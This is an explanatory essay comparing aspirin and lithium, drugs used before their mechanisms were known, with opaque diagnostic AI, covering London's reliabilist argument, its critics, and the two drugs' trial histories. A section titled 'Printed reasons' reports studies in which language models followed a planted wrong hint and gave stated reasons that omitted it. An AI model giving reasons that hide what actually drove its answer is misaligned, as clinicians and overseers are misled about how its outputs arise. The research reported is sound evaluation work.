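# Drugs used before their mechanisms were known as precedent for opaque diagnostic AI

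## The argument from unexplained drugs to unexplained diagnostic models

Doctors have often used treatments before anyone knew how they worked. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century without knowing its mechanism, and they have given lithium to people with severe mood swings for more than fifty years, although researchers can still only partly explain how it works. Some philosophers and clinicians now apply this history to software that diagnoses patients from scans or medical records in ways nobody can explain. They argue that medicine accepts an unexplained drug once trials show that it helps, so it should accept an unexplained diagnostic program once tests show that it is reliable. Critics reply that programs differ from drugs in ways that make the comparison invalid.

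The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, including many medical devices, to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024) point out in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* that the Act does not specify how much explanation this takes.

### Trials, models and error rates

A drug's mechanism of action is the series of physical or chemical steps by which it produces its effect. The mechanism of an antacid is easy to explain. A compound in the tablet reacts with stomach acid, the acid weakens, and the burning stops. For many other drugs, pharmacologists know only some of the steps.

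A randomised trial can show that a drug works without tracing the chain of causes from drug to outcome. Researchers assign patients by chance either to the drug or to a comparison, such as a dummy pill. Given enough patients, chance spreads age, severity of illness and everything nobody thought to measure evenly across the two groups. If one group does better by more than luck would explain, the drug made the difference. The trial shows that this drug, at this dose, changed the outcome the researchers measured in patients like those enrolled, but it doesn't show why.

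A diagnostic model is software that takes patient data and returns a diagnosis, or a probability that a disease is present or about to develop. Many of these models are neural networks. For example, a model might detect diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, in photographs of the back of the eye. Its developers collect thousands of photographs that eye specialists have labelled as diseased or healthy. The software turns each photograph into a list of numbers and passes them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds up the products and passes a result to the next layer. The last unit gives a number between 0 and 1, which the developers interpret as the probability of disease.

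The weights are random at first, and the output is useless. The training program compares the output with the specialists' labels, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. It repeats this many times over the whole collection, and no one ever enters a rule about what a diseased retina looks like. The developers then run the finished network on labelled photographs that were not used in training, to check that it has not merely memorised the ones that were.

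Developers usually report the result of that last test as error rates. Sensitivity is the share of diseased people whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears. A patient with a positive result wants a different figure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who really have the disease. It depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. If p is the share of them who have it, then

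positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)].

At a specialist clinic where 200 of 1,000 people have the disease, a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 180 of those 200 and 80 of the 800 healthy people, so 69% of the flagged people are ill. If the same model screens 1,000 members of the public, ten of whom have the disease, it flags nine of those ten and 99 healthy people, so only 8% of the flagged people are ill.

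### Three gaps in knowledge

"Unexplained" covers several kinds of ignorance in this debate, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

Nobody can yet trace every step by which lithium steadies mood. The missing steps are in the body, and more laboratory work may identify them.

With a neural network, the part experts don't understand is the computation. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) adopts a distinction from the computer scientist Anders Søgaard. Training opacity means experts cannot say how the training data produced the weights, and inference opacity means they cannot say why a given input leads to a given output. Such a model is called opaque, or a black box. Some models are instead opaque because their owner keeps the formula secret.

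When a model is opaque because of its complexity, no fact about how it works is missing. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, observe that the inner workings of even the most complicated program can be completely described. The description is too long and tangled for a person to understand. Lithium is nearly the reverse, because its explanation might fit on a textbook page but nobody knows it.

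People may also discover which feature drives a model's output without knowing why that feature accompanies the disease, or whether it will continue to do so. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes a related worry, "link uncertainty", from opacity in the strict sense, and adds that link uncertainty often originates outside the model.

Abgrall and colleagues give two examples. One research group built a model to predict deaths in intensive care and found that a priest's visit was among its strong predictors, presumably because staff and families tend to send for a priest when they expect a death. The prediction would go wrong wherever visiting customs differed. Another group examined models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays and found that some relied on the patient's position, or on the letter that radiographers place on the film to mark the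 right side of the body. In both cases the researchers partly worked out how the models made their predictions, and found that they relied on a doubtful link.

The comparison with drugs looks weakest on causation. A randomised trial can show that a drug causes recovery even when its mechanism is unknown, because patients are assigned to treatment by chance. A test on labelled images shows only that a pattern is correlated with the disease in those images. A letter printed on X-ray films, for example, can stay correlated with a lung disease for years without being related to the condition of the patients' lungs.

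### Printed reasons

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can explain in ordinary language why a diagnosis seems likely, which *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* lists as a key strength. These explanations do not necessarily remove the problem of opacity, because they may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

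Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested whether the answers of ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 depend on the reasoning the models give for them. They asked each model to answer 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States medical licensing examination, list up to five reasoning steps, and identify the words in the question that each step relied on. The models answered 86 to 92% correctly. The researchers then blacked out the words behind one step at a time and asked again. Only about one removal in ten changed the answer.

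That figure could have an innocent explanation, because examination questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. A model could lose a clue it had used and still reach the same answer from the others. Afolabi and colleagues treat the result as likely evidence, not proof.

In their other main experiment, which is harder to dismiss, they added a line to the question stating that a certain wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74 to 85% of cases, and accuracy fell to between 15 and 27%. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their reasons, and Claude mentioned it about half the time, so the stated reasons usually left out what had changed the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, cite a warning that hint tests can overstate this problem, but they consider any notable amount of it dangerous. Of the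 35 medical papers they sampled that were built around such printed reasoning, 14 relied on it as a true account of what the model had computed.

A larger experiment supports the same conclusion, though mostly on small, openly available models. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, altered clinical details in the questions, for instance by changing "acute" to "chronic". In 73% of cases, the printed reasoning did not reflect the change and the answer stayed the same. Two clinicians who reviewed a sample judged the original answer still defensible in almost every case, so the unchanged answer was often not a mistake. The printed reasoning is still suspect because it did not reflect the edit. For now, a language model that gives reasons is still opaque, and the argument from drugs applies to it as much as to an image classifier that gives none.

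### London's argument

The best-known version of that argument is in a 2019 essay by Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University. London was answering the view, stated in 1983 by the computer scientist William Swartout, that a program that advises doctors must be able to justify its advice by sound medical principles, as a human consultant must. London traces this view to the Greek notion of *techne*, a practical skill whose holder also knows the theory behind it. The modern example is the structural engineer, who can explain why a bridge will stand.

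London does not number the steps, but they can be set out like this:

1. In a field whose causes people know well, such as bridge building, experts can ground their decisions in explanations, and it is reasonable to expect them to.
2. Medicine is mostly not such a field. The causes of disease are often uncertain, and doctors prescribed aspirin, and still prescribe lithium, without knowing how the drug works.
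3. Where knowledge of causes is patchy, careful tests of whether something works are more trustworthy than theories about why it should.
4. Medicine already proceeds in this way, both with unexplained treatments and with the judgement of experienced clinicians, who often cannot say what their judgement rests on.
5. Researchers can test the accuracy of an opaque diagnostic model on a defined task, and compare it with that of doctors or simpler models.
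6. To prefer a less accurate method because it is easier to explain exposes patients to missed diseases and needless further tests.
7. So a general rule that medical models must be explainable is unjustified, and doctors may use an opaque model for the tasks on which it has proved accurate and reliable.

Aristotle offers an early precedent for putting tests before theories. He described the "empiric", a person with long experience and no theory, who knows that chicken is healthy but not that this is because its meat is lean. He thought such a person often gets better results than someone who has only the theory. He also warned against demanding an explanation in every subject alike, because establishing the fact is sometimes enough.

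London's more recent examples are treatments that failed or did harm despite having a plausible theory behind them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. Researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, and had to stop the trial early because those taking the supplements had higher rates of lung cancer and death. Nearly all drugs that enter development have a plausible theory behind them, yet about nine in ten never win approval, and half of those that reach the last and largest stage of trials fail there.

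This is good evidence that trials are more reliable than theories. It is weaker evidence for the conclusion about models, because the trials that overturned the theories followed patients to see who fell ill or died, whereas the usual evidence for a diagnostic model is a comparison of its output with labels. Aspirin and lithium show that medicine can use a drug without knowing its mechanism, but they cannot show that a score on a labelled data set is as good evidence as a drug trial.

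London seems aware of this, since the essay attaches strict conditions to its conclusion. Regulators should restrict each model to the tasks for which tests have shown it to be accurate, much as they approve a drug for named conditions, and should discourage other uses. Developers should test it on several data sets that reflect the variety of real clinics and find where it becomes inaccurate. Before it enters practice, researchers should compare it with standard care in prospective trials, which enrol patients and follow them over time, and should measure clinically important outcomes. Afterwards someone has to keep auditing it as clinical circumstances change.

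In the essay's most quoted phrase, London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", but only when nobody can give concrete assurance that the preference benefits patients enough to make up for the lost accuracy.

A well-known case from pneumonia care shows why the conditions matter. The computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues reported on a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die more accurately than the alternatives. It gave patients with asthma a lower than average risk of death. These patients did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Caruana's team chose a less accurate but transparent model in which they could correct the weight given to asthma. London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under the usual care, which is what its data covered, and that the mistake would be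 using it to decide who needs care most.

That reply is sound, but it requires someone to notice the difference between the two questions. A test on further records from the same hospitals would not have revealed that difference, because the asthma patients in those records had also gone to intensive care and survived. The network would have passed, and a hospital that then used it to decide whom to send home would have endangered asthma patients. Examining what the model relied on could have caught the problem, as could a trial that counted deaths, and London's position depends on someone running that trial.

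### Supporters, critics and a count of papers

In *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), the philosopher Thomas Grote calls London's view reliabilism, meaning that people may trust a model because it has been reliable, whether or not anyone can explain it. He describes its rationale as a consistency argument for judging models by the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. Applying the same standards rules out both a special demand for explanations and a special exemption from trials.

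The *OASIS +* paper, which presents a model that predicts deaths in hospital among intensive-care patients, proposes holding predictive models to the same standard as medications. It describes a trial that randomly assigns whether the doctors treating a patient see the model's results. Under this standard, hospitals should adopt the model if patients do better when their doctors see the results.

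McCoy and colleagues (2022) widened the list of precedents to include the painkiller paracetamol (acetaminophen), the diabetes drug metformin, many antidepressants, and gastric bypass, an operation for obesity whose effects surgeons do not fully understand. The operation is a useful addition because it shows that medicine tolerates missing mechanisms in treatments other than drugs. McCoy and colleagues see explainability as a means to trust and control, with little value in itself.

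Not every precedent of this sort is a good one. Abgrall and colleagues mention magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) among the tools that clinicians use without fully understanding them. Blackman and Veerapen side with London on the main question but reject this comparison, because the radiologists who interpret the scans do understand the physics. A doctor's ignorance matters less when a colleague can explain how the tool works, but no colleague can explain how lithium or a large neural network works. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, objects to the lithium comparison, arguing that doctors who prescribe the drug at least know which facts about the patient led them to it.

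Blackman and Veerapen's paper is the most systematic survey of the dispute. On 1 May 2024 they searched six databases in medicine, technology and philosophy for peer-reviewed work in English that argued for or against the need for explainable clinical AI, excluding papers that only stated an opinion. They included 34 publications from 25 journals over six years, coded them line by line, sorted the arguments into nine themes and recorded which side each paper took. They found no consensus and no shift towards either side over time.

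The papers repeatedly mentioned London, whom the reliabilists cited, and Luciano Floridi, who took the opposing side and wanted to add explicability to the four principles of medical ethics (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice). The split among the 34 papers shows what people who write about the subject think, but it isn't evidence that both sides have equally good arguments.

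The two reviewers conclude that the literature so far does not show that explainability is necessary, provided that a clinician makes the decision and treats the model as one source among several. They do find a compelling case against opaque models that act on their own. To show that medicine already works with unexplained advice, they point out that about half the recommendations in clinical practice guidelines rest on expert opinion without direct evidence. That is true, but one could as easily take it as a reason to improve the guidelines.

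One of their arguments is mathematical. Explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so requiring explainability can never improve the best achievable performance. This is correct as a statement about sets, but little follows from it about the models a hospital can actually buy, none of which is the best possible. Abgrall and colleagues report that on detailed, structured medical data the gap between interpretable and more complex models is often minimal. Where that holds, the loss in performance London warns of is small and the dispute matters much less. It matters more for images, where simple models have less to work with.

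### Questions to put to each case

Suppose one grants London that a missing explanation is no bar in itself. The precedent then helps a particular model only if the model has the sort of evidence that made the unexplained drugs acceptable. Three questions bring this out, and they apply to a drug as well as to a program:

1. Did the evidence concern what happened to patients?
2. Is the product in use the same as the product that researchers tested?
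3. Does the result hold for patients who were not in the study?

A painkiller can relieve a patient's pain directly, but a diagnosis helps only if a doctor notices it, believes it and acts on it, and if the treatment that follows helps the patient. One of the critics Blackman and Veerapen quote complains that the case for accuracy assumes all of these steps will happen. Accuracy can therefore work like a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome patients care about. Surrogates don't always predict that outcome well, so researchers have to study the outcome itself to find out whether a given surrogate does.

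People rarely have to ask whether an old drug is still the same product, because a lithium salt is the same compound this year as last, but software is easy to alter. A locked model stays fixed after approval, while an adaptive one keeps changing as it receives new data, and a company can replace either kind with a new version. After either change, the trial results describe a product no longer in use.

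New patients are a problem for drugs as well, since people in trials are often younger or healthier than those in the clinic. Grote thinks the problem is worse for models, because a change of hospital can reduce a model's accuracy but would seldom reduce a drug's effect. The cause is usually called dataset shift, a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it is used on. *Stop comparing spells*, a recent defence of reasoning from mechanisms, adds that such failures can go unnoticed until someone is harmed. Even a model that keeps its sensitivity and specificity in a new setting may mislead there. In the example above, moving from the specialist clinic to public screening cut the share of correct alarms from 69% to 8%.

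## Aspirin, used for seventy years before its mechanism was found

Aspirin is chemically related to a substance in willow bark, which people in the ancient world took for pain. The best-known early report on the bark is a letter that Edward Stone, an Oxfordshire clergyman, wrote to the president of the Royal Society in April 1763. It was printed as *An Account of the Success of the Bark of the Willow*.

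About six years earlier, Stone had tasted willow bark, and its bitterness reminded him of Peruvian bark, the standard remedy for agues (fevers that come and go). Many agues were malaria, and Peruvian bark worked because it contains quinine, which kills the malaria parasite. Stone guessed that willow bark might also treat agues. He was encouraged by the maxim that remedies grow near the causes of disease, since willows grow in wet ground, where agues were common. Neither a plant's bitterness nor where it grows is a good reason to expect it to work as a drug.

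To test the idea, he dried a pound of bark on the outside of a baker's oven, powdered it, and gave 20 grains (1.3 grams) every four hours between fits, later raising the dose to a dram, three times as much. Over five years he treated about fifty people, without the usual bleeding or purging, so that he could credit any change to the bark. He wrote that it failed only in a few stubborn agues, and that he cleared those by adding a fifth part of Peruvian bark.

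Willow bark contains salicylates, which lower fever, so Stone's bad reasoning led him to a real drug. But he concluded that the bark had all the properties of Peruvian bark, and willow doesn't kill the malaria parasite. Wood (2015), in *From plant extract to molecular panacea*, suggests that the agues that needed the extra ingredient were probably malaria, and puts the salicylate content of the powder at around 2%. At that strength, a dram held about 80 milligrams, a quarter of the dose in an old five-grain aspirin tablet. Some of the fifty patients presumably got better because fevers often pass, and without an untreated group Stone could not have known how many.

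In 1897 Felix Hoffmann, a chemist at the German company Bayer, described a pure form of acetylsalicylic acid. His superior Arthur Eichengrün later claimed much of the credit, and Wood thinks the claim has merit. Older salicylate medicines worked but irritated the stomach. Bayer registered the name Aspirin on 1 February 1899, according to *Acetylsalicylic Acid*, and sold the drug for pain, fever and inflamed joints. Buyers could tell within hours whether a headache had gone, so their experience was evidence of what the drug did for patients, but only of effects that were quick and easy to feel.

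### How aspirin works

By 1971 the British pharmacologist John Vane had a sensitive test for prostaglandins, short-lived substances that carry signals between neighbouring cells. He ran fluid over strips of animal tissue that contracted or relaxed when prostaglandins were present. One weekend that year, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center, Vane guessed that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins and realised he could easily check. He was right, and this one action explained all three of aspirin's familiar effects, because prostaglandins promote inflammation and fever and strengthen pain signals.

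Later work filled in the steps, which PDB-101's *Molecule of the Month* sets out in plain terms:

1. Cells release arachidonic acid, a fatty acid, from their membranes.
2. The acid travels up a narrow tunnel into an enzyme called cyclooxygenase, or COX, which adds oxygen to it. Other enzymes turn the product into different prostaglandins and related substances, depending on the cell.
3. Aspirin enters the same tunnel. It consists of salicylic acid with a small acetyl group attached, and it transfers that group to serine, one of the amino acids in the tunnel.
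4. The acetyl group stays there and keeps arachidonic acid out. That molecule of enzyme never makes prostaglandins again.

A low dose of aspirin prevents clots because it disables the enzyme COX permanently. Platelets, the cell fragments that clump together to start a clot, use COX to make thromboxane, which encourages clumping. The cells lining blood vessels use it to make prostacyclin, which has the opposite effect. *The Road to Low-Dose Aspirin Therapy for the Prevention of Preeclampsia* explains that the lining cells can replace the disabled enzyme because they have nuclei, whereas platelets have none and cannot. A platelet exposed to aspirin therefore stays disabled for the rest of its life, about seven to ten days.

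A simplified calculation, which assumes that each daily dose disables half the working enzyme in both platelets and the cells of the vessel lining, and that the body replaces a tenth of its platelets every day, shows how the effect builds up. The vessel lining has recovered by the next dose. In the platelets, the share of enzyme still working falls to 50% after the first dose, 28% after the second and 17% after the third, then levels off near 9%. Real doses suppress more of the enzyme than this. *Platelet activation, aspirin, and cancer* reports that 30 to 100 milligrams a day suppresses more than 97% of its activity in platelets.

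How long doctors used aspirin without an explanation depends on what counts as an explanation. Vane's discovery came 72 years after the launch. The American Society of Hematology's *Milestones in Antiplatelet Drugs* (2008) dates the mechanism to 1975, when researchers at Washington University in St. Louis worked out what aspirin does to the enzyme. The University of Chicago Chronicle's *How aspirin works* (1995) called the drug a mystery "until now", because a Chicago team had just used X-rays to locate the acetyl group inside the tunnel. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain uses the 1995 date in *Intellectual Debt*, and it also fits London's phrase "nearly a century".

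London's argument holds whichever of these dates is used, because even seventy years is a long time to prescribe a painkiller without knowing how it works. But the longer figure could suggest that doctors knew nothing about the mechanism until the 1990s. By then they were also giving aspirin to prevent heart attacks, and they began doing so on a large scale only after they knew at least part of the mechanism.

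### Craven's patients and the trials that followed

Lawrence Craven, a general practitioner in Glendale, California, noticed in the 1940s that many patients who chewed aspirin gum after having their tonsils out bled badly enough to need hospital care. Some doctors suspected that clots caused heart attacks, so Craven reasoned that a drug that made people bleed might prevent them. *Aspirin 4000 years and still learning* adds that he thought women had fewer heart attacks because they took more aspirin, which men considered unmanly.

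Craven first reported on 400 patients, none of whom had a heart attack between 1948 and 1950. By 1956 he was reporting on about 8,000 people, with no detectable clots in the heart or brain over eight years among those who had taken aspirin faithfully.

That result is too good to be true. Later trials in high-risk patients found that aspirin prevents about a quarter of heart attacks, strokes and deaths from these causes, so a group of 8,000 should still have had many. Craven had no comparison group, and he counted only patients who took aspirin faithfully, so it would have been easy to decide that anyone who fell ill had not. His figures would therefore have looked much the same if aspirin did nothing, although he was right that it prevents heart attacks.

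A better theory did not prevent bad practice either. Aneuryn Hughes, a Welsh researcher, had studied platelets since 1956 and knew that aspirin reduced their clumping. Smith, Elwood and colleagues (2014) recount in *The Aspirin Foundation Scientific Conference* that Hughes gave heart patients 5 grams a day, refused to lower the dose, and abandoned the treatment when 6% of them had stomach bleeds. Doctors now give many patients 75 milligrams a day.

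The first randomised trial in heart-attack patients began in Cardiff in 1970, a year before Vane's discovery. Peter Elwood, who led it, recalls in the James Lind Library's *The first randomized trial of aspirin for heart attack* that the idea came from haematologists who had seen aspirin make platelets less sticky. They did not yet know how it did this.

Early in 1972, a pharmacologist in Boston reported by telephone that patients in hospital after a heart attack were less likely than other patients to have taken aspirin recently. Either aspirin prevented heart attacks, or it made them so deadly that people who had taken it died before anyone could interview them. If the second explanation was right, Elwood's aspirin trial was killing people, so his team broke the code that concealed who was taking aspirin and who was taking placebo. They found six deaths on aspirin and eleven on placebo,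 and continued the trial. By the final count, 47 of the 1,239 men had died on aspirin and 61 on placebo, a difference that chance could still explain.

Five more trials followed, and none of the six on its own found a clear difference in deaths. In 1980 the Oxford statistician Richard Peto combined their results, which covered nearly 11,000 patients, and found a reduction in repeat heart attacks that chance could not plausibly explain. This persuaded Peto and his colleagues to include aspirin in a much larger trial.

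That trial was ISIS-2, which the ISIS-2 Collaborative Group (1988) reported in *Randomised Trial of Intravenous Streptokinase, Oral Aspirin, Both, or Neither*. It enrolled 17,187 people at 417 hospitals within 24 hours of a suspected heart attack. The investigators randomly assigned each patient to an infusion of either streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots, or a placebo. Separately, they randomly assigned each patient to a month of either aspirin, at 160 milligrams a day, or placebo tablets. With the four resulting groups, they could test each drug and the combination in the same trial.

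| Treatment | Deaths from heart and blood-vessel causes within five weeks |
|---|---|
| Aspirin, with or without streptokinase | 804 of 8,587 (9.4%) |
| Dummy tablets, with or without streptokinase | 1,016 of 8,600 (11.8%) |
| Both drugs | 343 of 4,292 (8.0%) |
| Neither drug | 568 of 4,300 (13.2%) |

Aspirin therefore prevented about 24 deaths for every 1,000 patients treated, or one for every 42. It also halved non-fatal repeat heart attacks in hospital, from 2.0% to 1.0%, and did not significantly increase bleeding in the brain or bleeds that required a transfusion. Smith and colleagues describe an expert who refused to enter patients in the trial because he was certain that aspirin could not work, but who adopted both drugs when the results came out.

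### What the mechanism added

Vane's discovery came too late to inspire the Cardiff trial, but work on the enzyme helped the ISIS-2 investigators choose a dose. They knew that 40 milligrams a day would eventually block nearly all the enzyme in platelets, but patients in the middle of a heart attack could not wait for that. A larger dose would act on the first day, while a much larger one would add little benefit and cause more stomach damage. So they chose 160 milligrams and had patients crush, suck or chew the first tablet. Finding the dose by trial alone would have required comparing several doses, each in thousands of patients.

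Trials later supported the laboratory findings. *Variability in the Responsiveness to Low-Dose Aspirin* (Rocca and Petrucci, 2012) reports that protection stops increasing at daily doses between 75 and 160 milligrams, close to the dose at which the effect on platelets reaches its maximum.

Drug companies also used the mechanism to design new painkillers, most of which they later withdrew because the drugs caused heart attacks and strokes, some of them fatal. The body has two main forms of the enzyme. COX-1 does routine work, including in the stomach, and COX-2 appears mostly in inflamed tissue. Companies expected a drug that blocked only COX-2 to relieve pain without causing ulcers, and in 2001 PDB-101 described the new drugs as free of aspirin's unpleasant side effects. The theory behind them was correct but incomplete. Wood gives the likely reason for the harm: the lining of blood vessels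 seems to rely on COX-2 to make prostacyclin, which restrains clotting, while platelets use COX-1 to make thromboxane, which promotes it. Blocking only COX-2 removes the prostacyclin and leaves the thromboxane.

### Healthy older people

Knowing how aspirin works doesn't settle whether healthy people should take it. In October 2013 two professors argued about this on BBC television. Elwood recommended aspirin for most older people. Peter Sever replied that bleeding would outweigh the benefit even in people at moderately raised risk of heart disease. They could disagree while accepting the same account of what aspirin does to platelets, because the effect that prevents harmful clots also hinders the clots that stop bleeding.

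The ASPREE trial tested aspirin in 19,114 people in Australia and the United States who had no heart disease, dementia or serious disability. The minimum age was 70, or 65 for Black and Hispanic Americans. Half took 100 milligrams of aspirin a day and half took a placebo, for a median of 4.7 years. The main measure was how long people lived without dementia or lasting physical disability.

John McNeil and colleagues published the results in 2018. For every 1,000 people followed for a year, 21.5 in the aspirin group died or developed dementia or lasting disability, against 21.2 on placebo. The rates of heart attacks, strokes and related events were 10.7 on aspirin and 11.3 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Major bleeding was clearly more common on aspirin, at 8.6 against 6.2. More people also died on aspirin, 5.9% against 5.2%, and cancer accounted for most of the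 difference. The investigators urged caution about that finding because earlier trials had not shown it.

Aspirin saves lives after a heart attack but can be useless in healthy people, because its benefit shrinks as the starting risk falls and the bleeding it causes does not shrink with it. If aspirin had prevented a fifth of the 11.3 events per 1,000 people each year in the placebo group, it would have spared about 2.3 people per 1,000, while the extra bleeding harmed 2.4. These rates had to be measured in a trial of healthy people, since they could not be worked out from aspirin's chemistry or from ISIS-2, which tested the drug in heart attack patients.

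### Reye's syndrome

Aspirin had been on sale for about eighty years before researchers found good evidence linking it to Reye's syndrome in children. In this rare and often fatal illness, the brain swells and the liver fails, usually as a child is recovering from influenza or chickenpox. The Australian pathologist Douglas Reye described it in 1963.

In 1980 Karen Starko and colleagues compared seven children in Arizona who had developed Reye's syndrome with 16 classmates who had been ill at the same time but did not develop it. All seven had taken aspirin or another salicylate, as had eight of the 16. Such a small study could easily mislead, and sicker children might have been given more aspirin, but larger studies found the same pattern. In a US Public Health Service study published in 1987, 96% of 27 children with the syndrome had taken salicylates, against 38% of 140 comparison children.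 Health authorities issued warnings, and parents switched to other medicines. Reported American cases fell from 555 in the peak year of 1979–80 to no more than 36 a year from 1987. Part of the fall may reflect better diagnosis, since doctors were learning to recognise inherited disorders that resemble the syndrome.

The danger went unnoticed through decades of use because the children given aspirin for a fever already had an infection, which seemed the obvious cause. Even at the peak, fewer than one American child in 100,000 had a reported case in a year, so a trial with several thousand children might not have included one. Long use is good evidence against harms that are common or that people would naturally connect with the drug, but poor evidence against a rare harm that looks like the illness the drug was meant to treat.

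Knowing aspirin's mechanism had not alerted researchers to the risk either. Starko's study appeared nine years after Vane's discovery, and researchers still have not established how aspirin contributes to Reye's syndrome.

### Intellectual debt

Zittrain uses aspirin to introduce the idea of intellectual debt, which people incur when they adopt an answer that works and leave the explanation for later. By his dating, aspirin's explanation took a century. He doesn't object to all such debt, and thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody could explain it. He worries about how the debt accumulates. Unexplained drugs may interact, and the number of possible combinations grows very fast. Twenty drugs make 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of any size. He writes that doctors discover many interactions only after the drugs are on sale and patients come to harm.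 Machine learning produces unexplained answers in many more fields, and the output of one model may become the input of another.

Aspirin supports part of this. Rocca and Petrucci describe how some common painkillers compete with aspirin for the same place in the enzyme's tunnel. Aspirin leaves the blood quickly, so if another painkiller is in the way, aspirin may be gone before the tunnel is free, and the platelets keep working. Because people buy these painkillers without a prescription, it is hard to estimate how many lose aspirin's protection this way. Someone who knows about the tunnel can foresee this danger, which would not be apparent from knowing only that both drugs relieve pain.

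ISIS-2 shows another way to deal with interactions, which is to test the drugs separately and together. Streptokinase alone cut the odds of death by 25% and aspirin alone by 23%. If neither drug interfered with the other, the two together should have left 0.75 × 0.77, or 58%, of the original odds, a cut of 42%, which is what the investigators observed. Establishing this took four groups and a great many patients, but no theory. The method becomes impractical as the number of drugs rises, which is Zittrain's point, but hospitals could use it for a pair of diagnostic models they plan to run together.

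The rest of aspirin's history fits the debt metaphor less well. Researchers explained the drug in stages, and the early findings, on platelets and then on the enzyme, proved useful long before anyone saw the crystal structure. These findings didn't reveal the danger to children, and the COX-2 drugs harmed people whose doctors were acting on an explanation of how the drugs worked.

Zittrain proposes keeping a record of where unexplained answers are used, and depositing data sets and algorithms where academics can study them. The deposits would have to include every new version of a model, because the maker may replace a version before anyone has explained how it works, a problem that researchers studying aspirin never had.

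## Lithium, a drug still only partly explained

Aspirin had been on sale for 72 years when Vane discovered how it works. Psychiatrists have used lithium for 77 years, and researchers still disagree about its mechanism.

Lithium is a soft metal, chemically similar to sodium. Patients swallow it as a salt, usually lithium carbonate, to treat bipolar disorder, in which people have periods of mania (extreme energy and elation, often with reckless behaviour and little sleep) and usually periods of depression.

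### Cade's guinea pigs and patients

John Cade, an Australian psychiatrist, did his experiments alone in a disused hospital kitchen. He suspected that mania came from an excess of some normal product of the body, and he looked for it by injecting patients' urine into guinea pigs. Urea, the main waste product in urine, can kill a guinea pig, and Cade wanted to know whether uric acid made it deadlier. Uric acid hardly dissolves in water, so he used its most soluble salt, lithium urate.

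The mixture was much less poisonous than Cade expected. Schioldann's *History of the Introduction of Lithium into Medicine and Psychiatry* reports that in the next experiment, a dose of urea killed five of ten guinea pigs, while the same dose with lithium carbonate added killed none of ten. Cade then injected lithium carbonate without urea. After about two hours the animals became so lethargic that he could turn them on their backs, and they "merely lay there and gazed placidly back at him".

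Cade took the rodents' stillness for a calming effect and thought of mania. The psychiatrist Robert Belmaker (2025), in *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?*, suggests that the discovery was "a comedy of errors". Lithium injected into the abdomen causes painful ulcers, which would keep a rodent still, and the theory about uric acid was false. According to *Lithium and Therapeutic Targeting of GSK-3*, Victorian physicians had already given lithium for gout because it dissolved uric acid in the laboratory, and a few extended the treatment to mania and depression.

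Cade first took lithium himself and noticed no ill effects. On 29 March 1948 he began giving it to patients, ten with mania, six with schizophrenia and three with severe depression. All ten manic patients improved within days or a couple of weeks, and those who stopped taking lithium became ill again. Three of the patients with schizophrenia grew calmer but did not otherwise recover, and the depressed patients did not change. Schioldann notes that Cade wondered whether mania came from a lack of lithium in the body. The drug's effect did not show this, because a drug can relieve a condition that isn't caused by a lack of it, as aspirin relieves headaches.

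Like Craven with aspirin, Cade had no comparison group, but his results are far more convincing. Seven of the ten patients had recurrent mania, which comes and goes, so some of them might have recovered anyway. The other three had chronic mania. Luck is a poor explanation when people who have been manic for a long time recover soon after starting a drug and become ill again when treatment stops.

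### Deaths from salt substitutes

In 1948 American companies began selling lithium chloride, which tastes salty, to people whose doctors had forbidden them ordinary salt. In February 1949 Time magazine reported that two patients of a Cleveland clinic had died and five others were ill, apparently from one of these products, Westsal. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned the public, "Stop using this dangerous poison at once." Doctors soon reported another death, and the FDA banned lithium until 1970. Schioldann found no formal ban in any other country. Cade's paper on mania came out about six months after the warning.

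The customers for these products were among the people most at risk from lithium. The kidneys clear lithium from the body, but they retain it when sodium is scarce. Many of the buyers had heart or kidney disease and were eating very little sodium. They sprinkled lithium on their food to taste, and nobody measured how much was in their blood.

One of Cade's own patients also died. Lees recounts in *Lithium* that Cade then banned the drug for a time at the Melbourne hospital he ran.

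### Schou's trials and the "therapeutic myth"

Mogens Schou, a Danish psychiatrist, thought the Australian reports were promising but not rigorous enough. In an interview published by Samizdat Health (2020), he recalled that around 1950 psychiatrists had no active treatment for manic-depressive illness, now called bipolar disorder, except electroconvulsive therapy. They gave barbiturates for mania and opium drops for depression, but nobody had proved that either worked.

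In 1954, Schou and colleagues published their trial of lithium in 38 manic patients at a hospital in Risskov. Some patients took lithium openly. For the others, Schou randomly chose who started on lithium and who on placebo, and the team switched the two every fortnight. (He remembered throwing dice, but *The Rise of a Legend* reports that he tossed a coin.) Three colleagues treated and observed the patients, whom Schou never saw.

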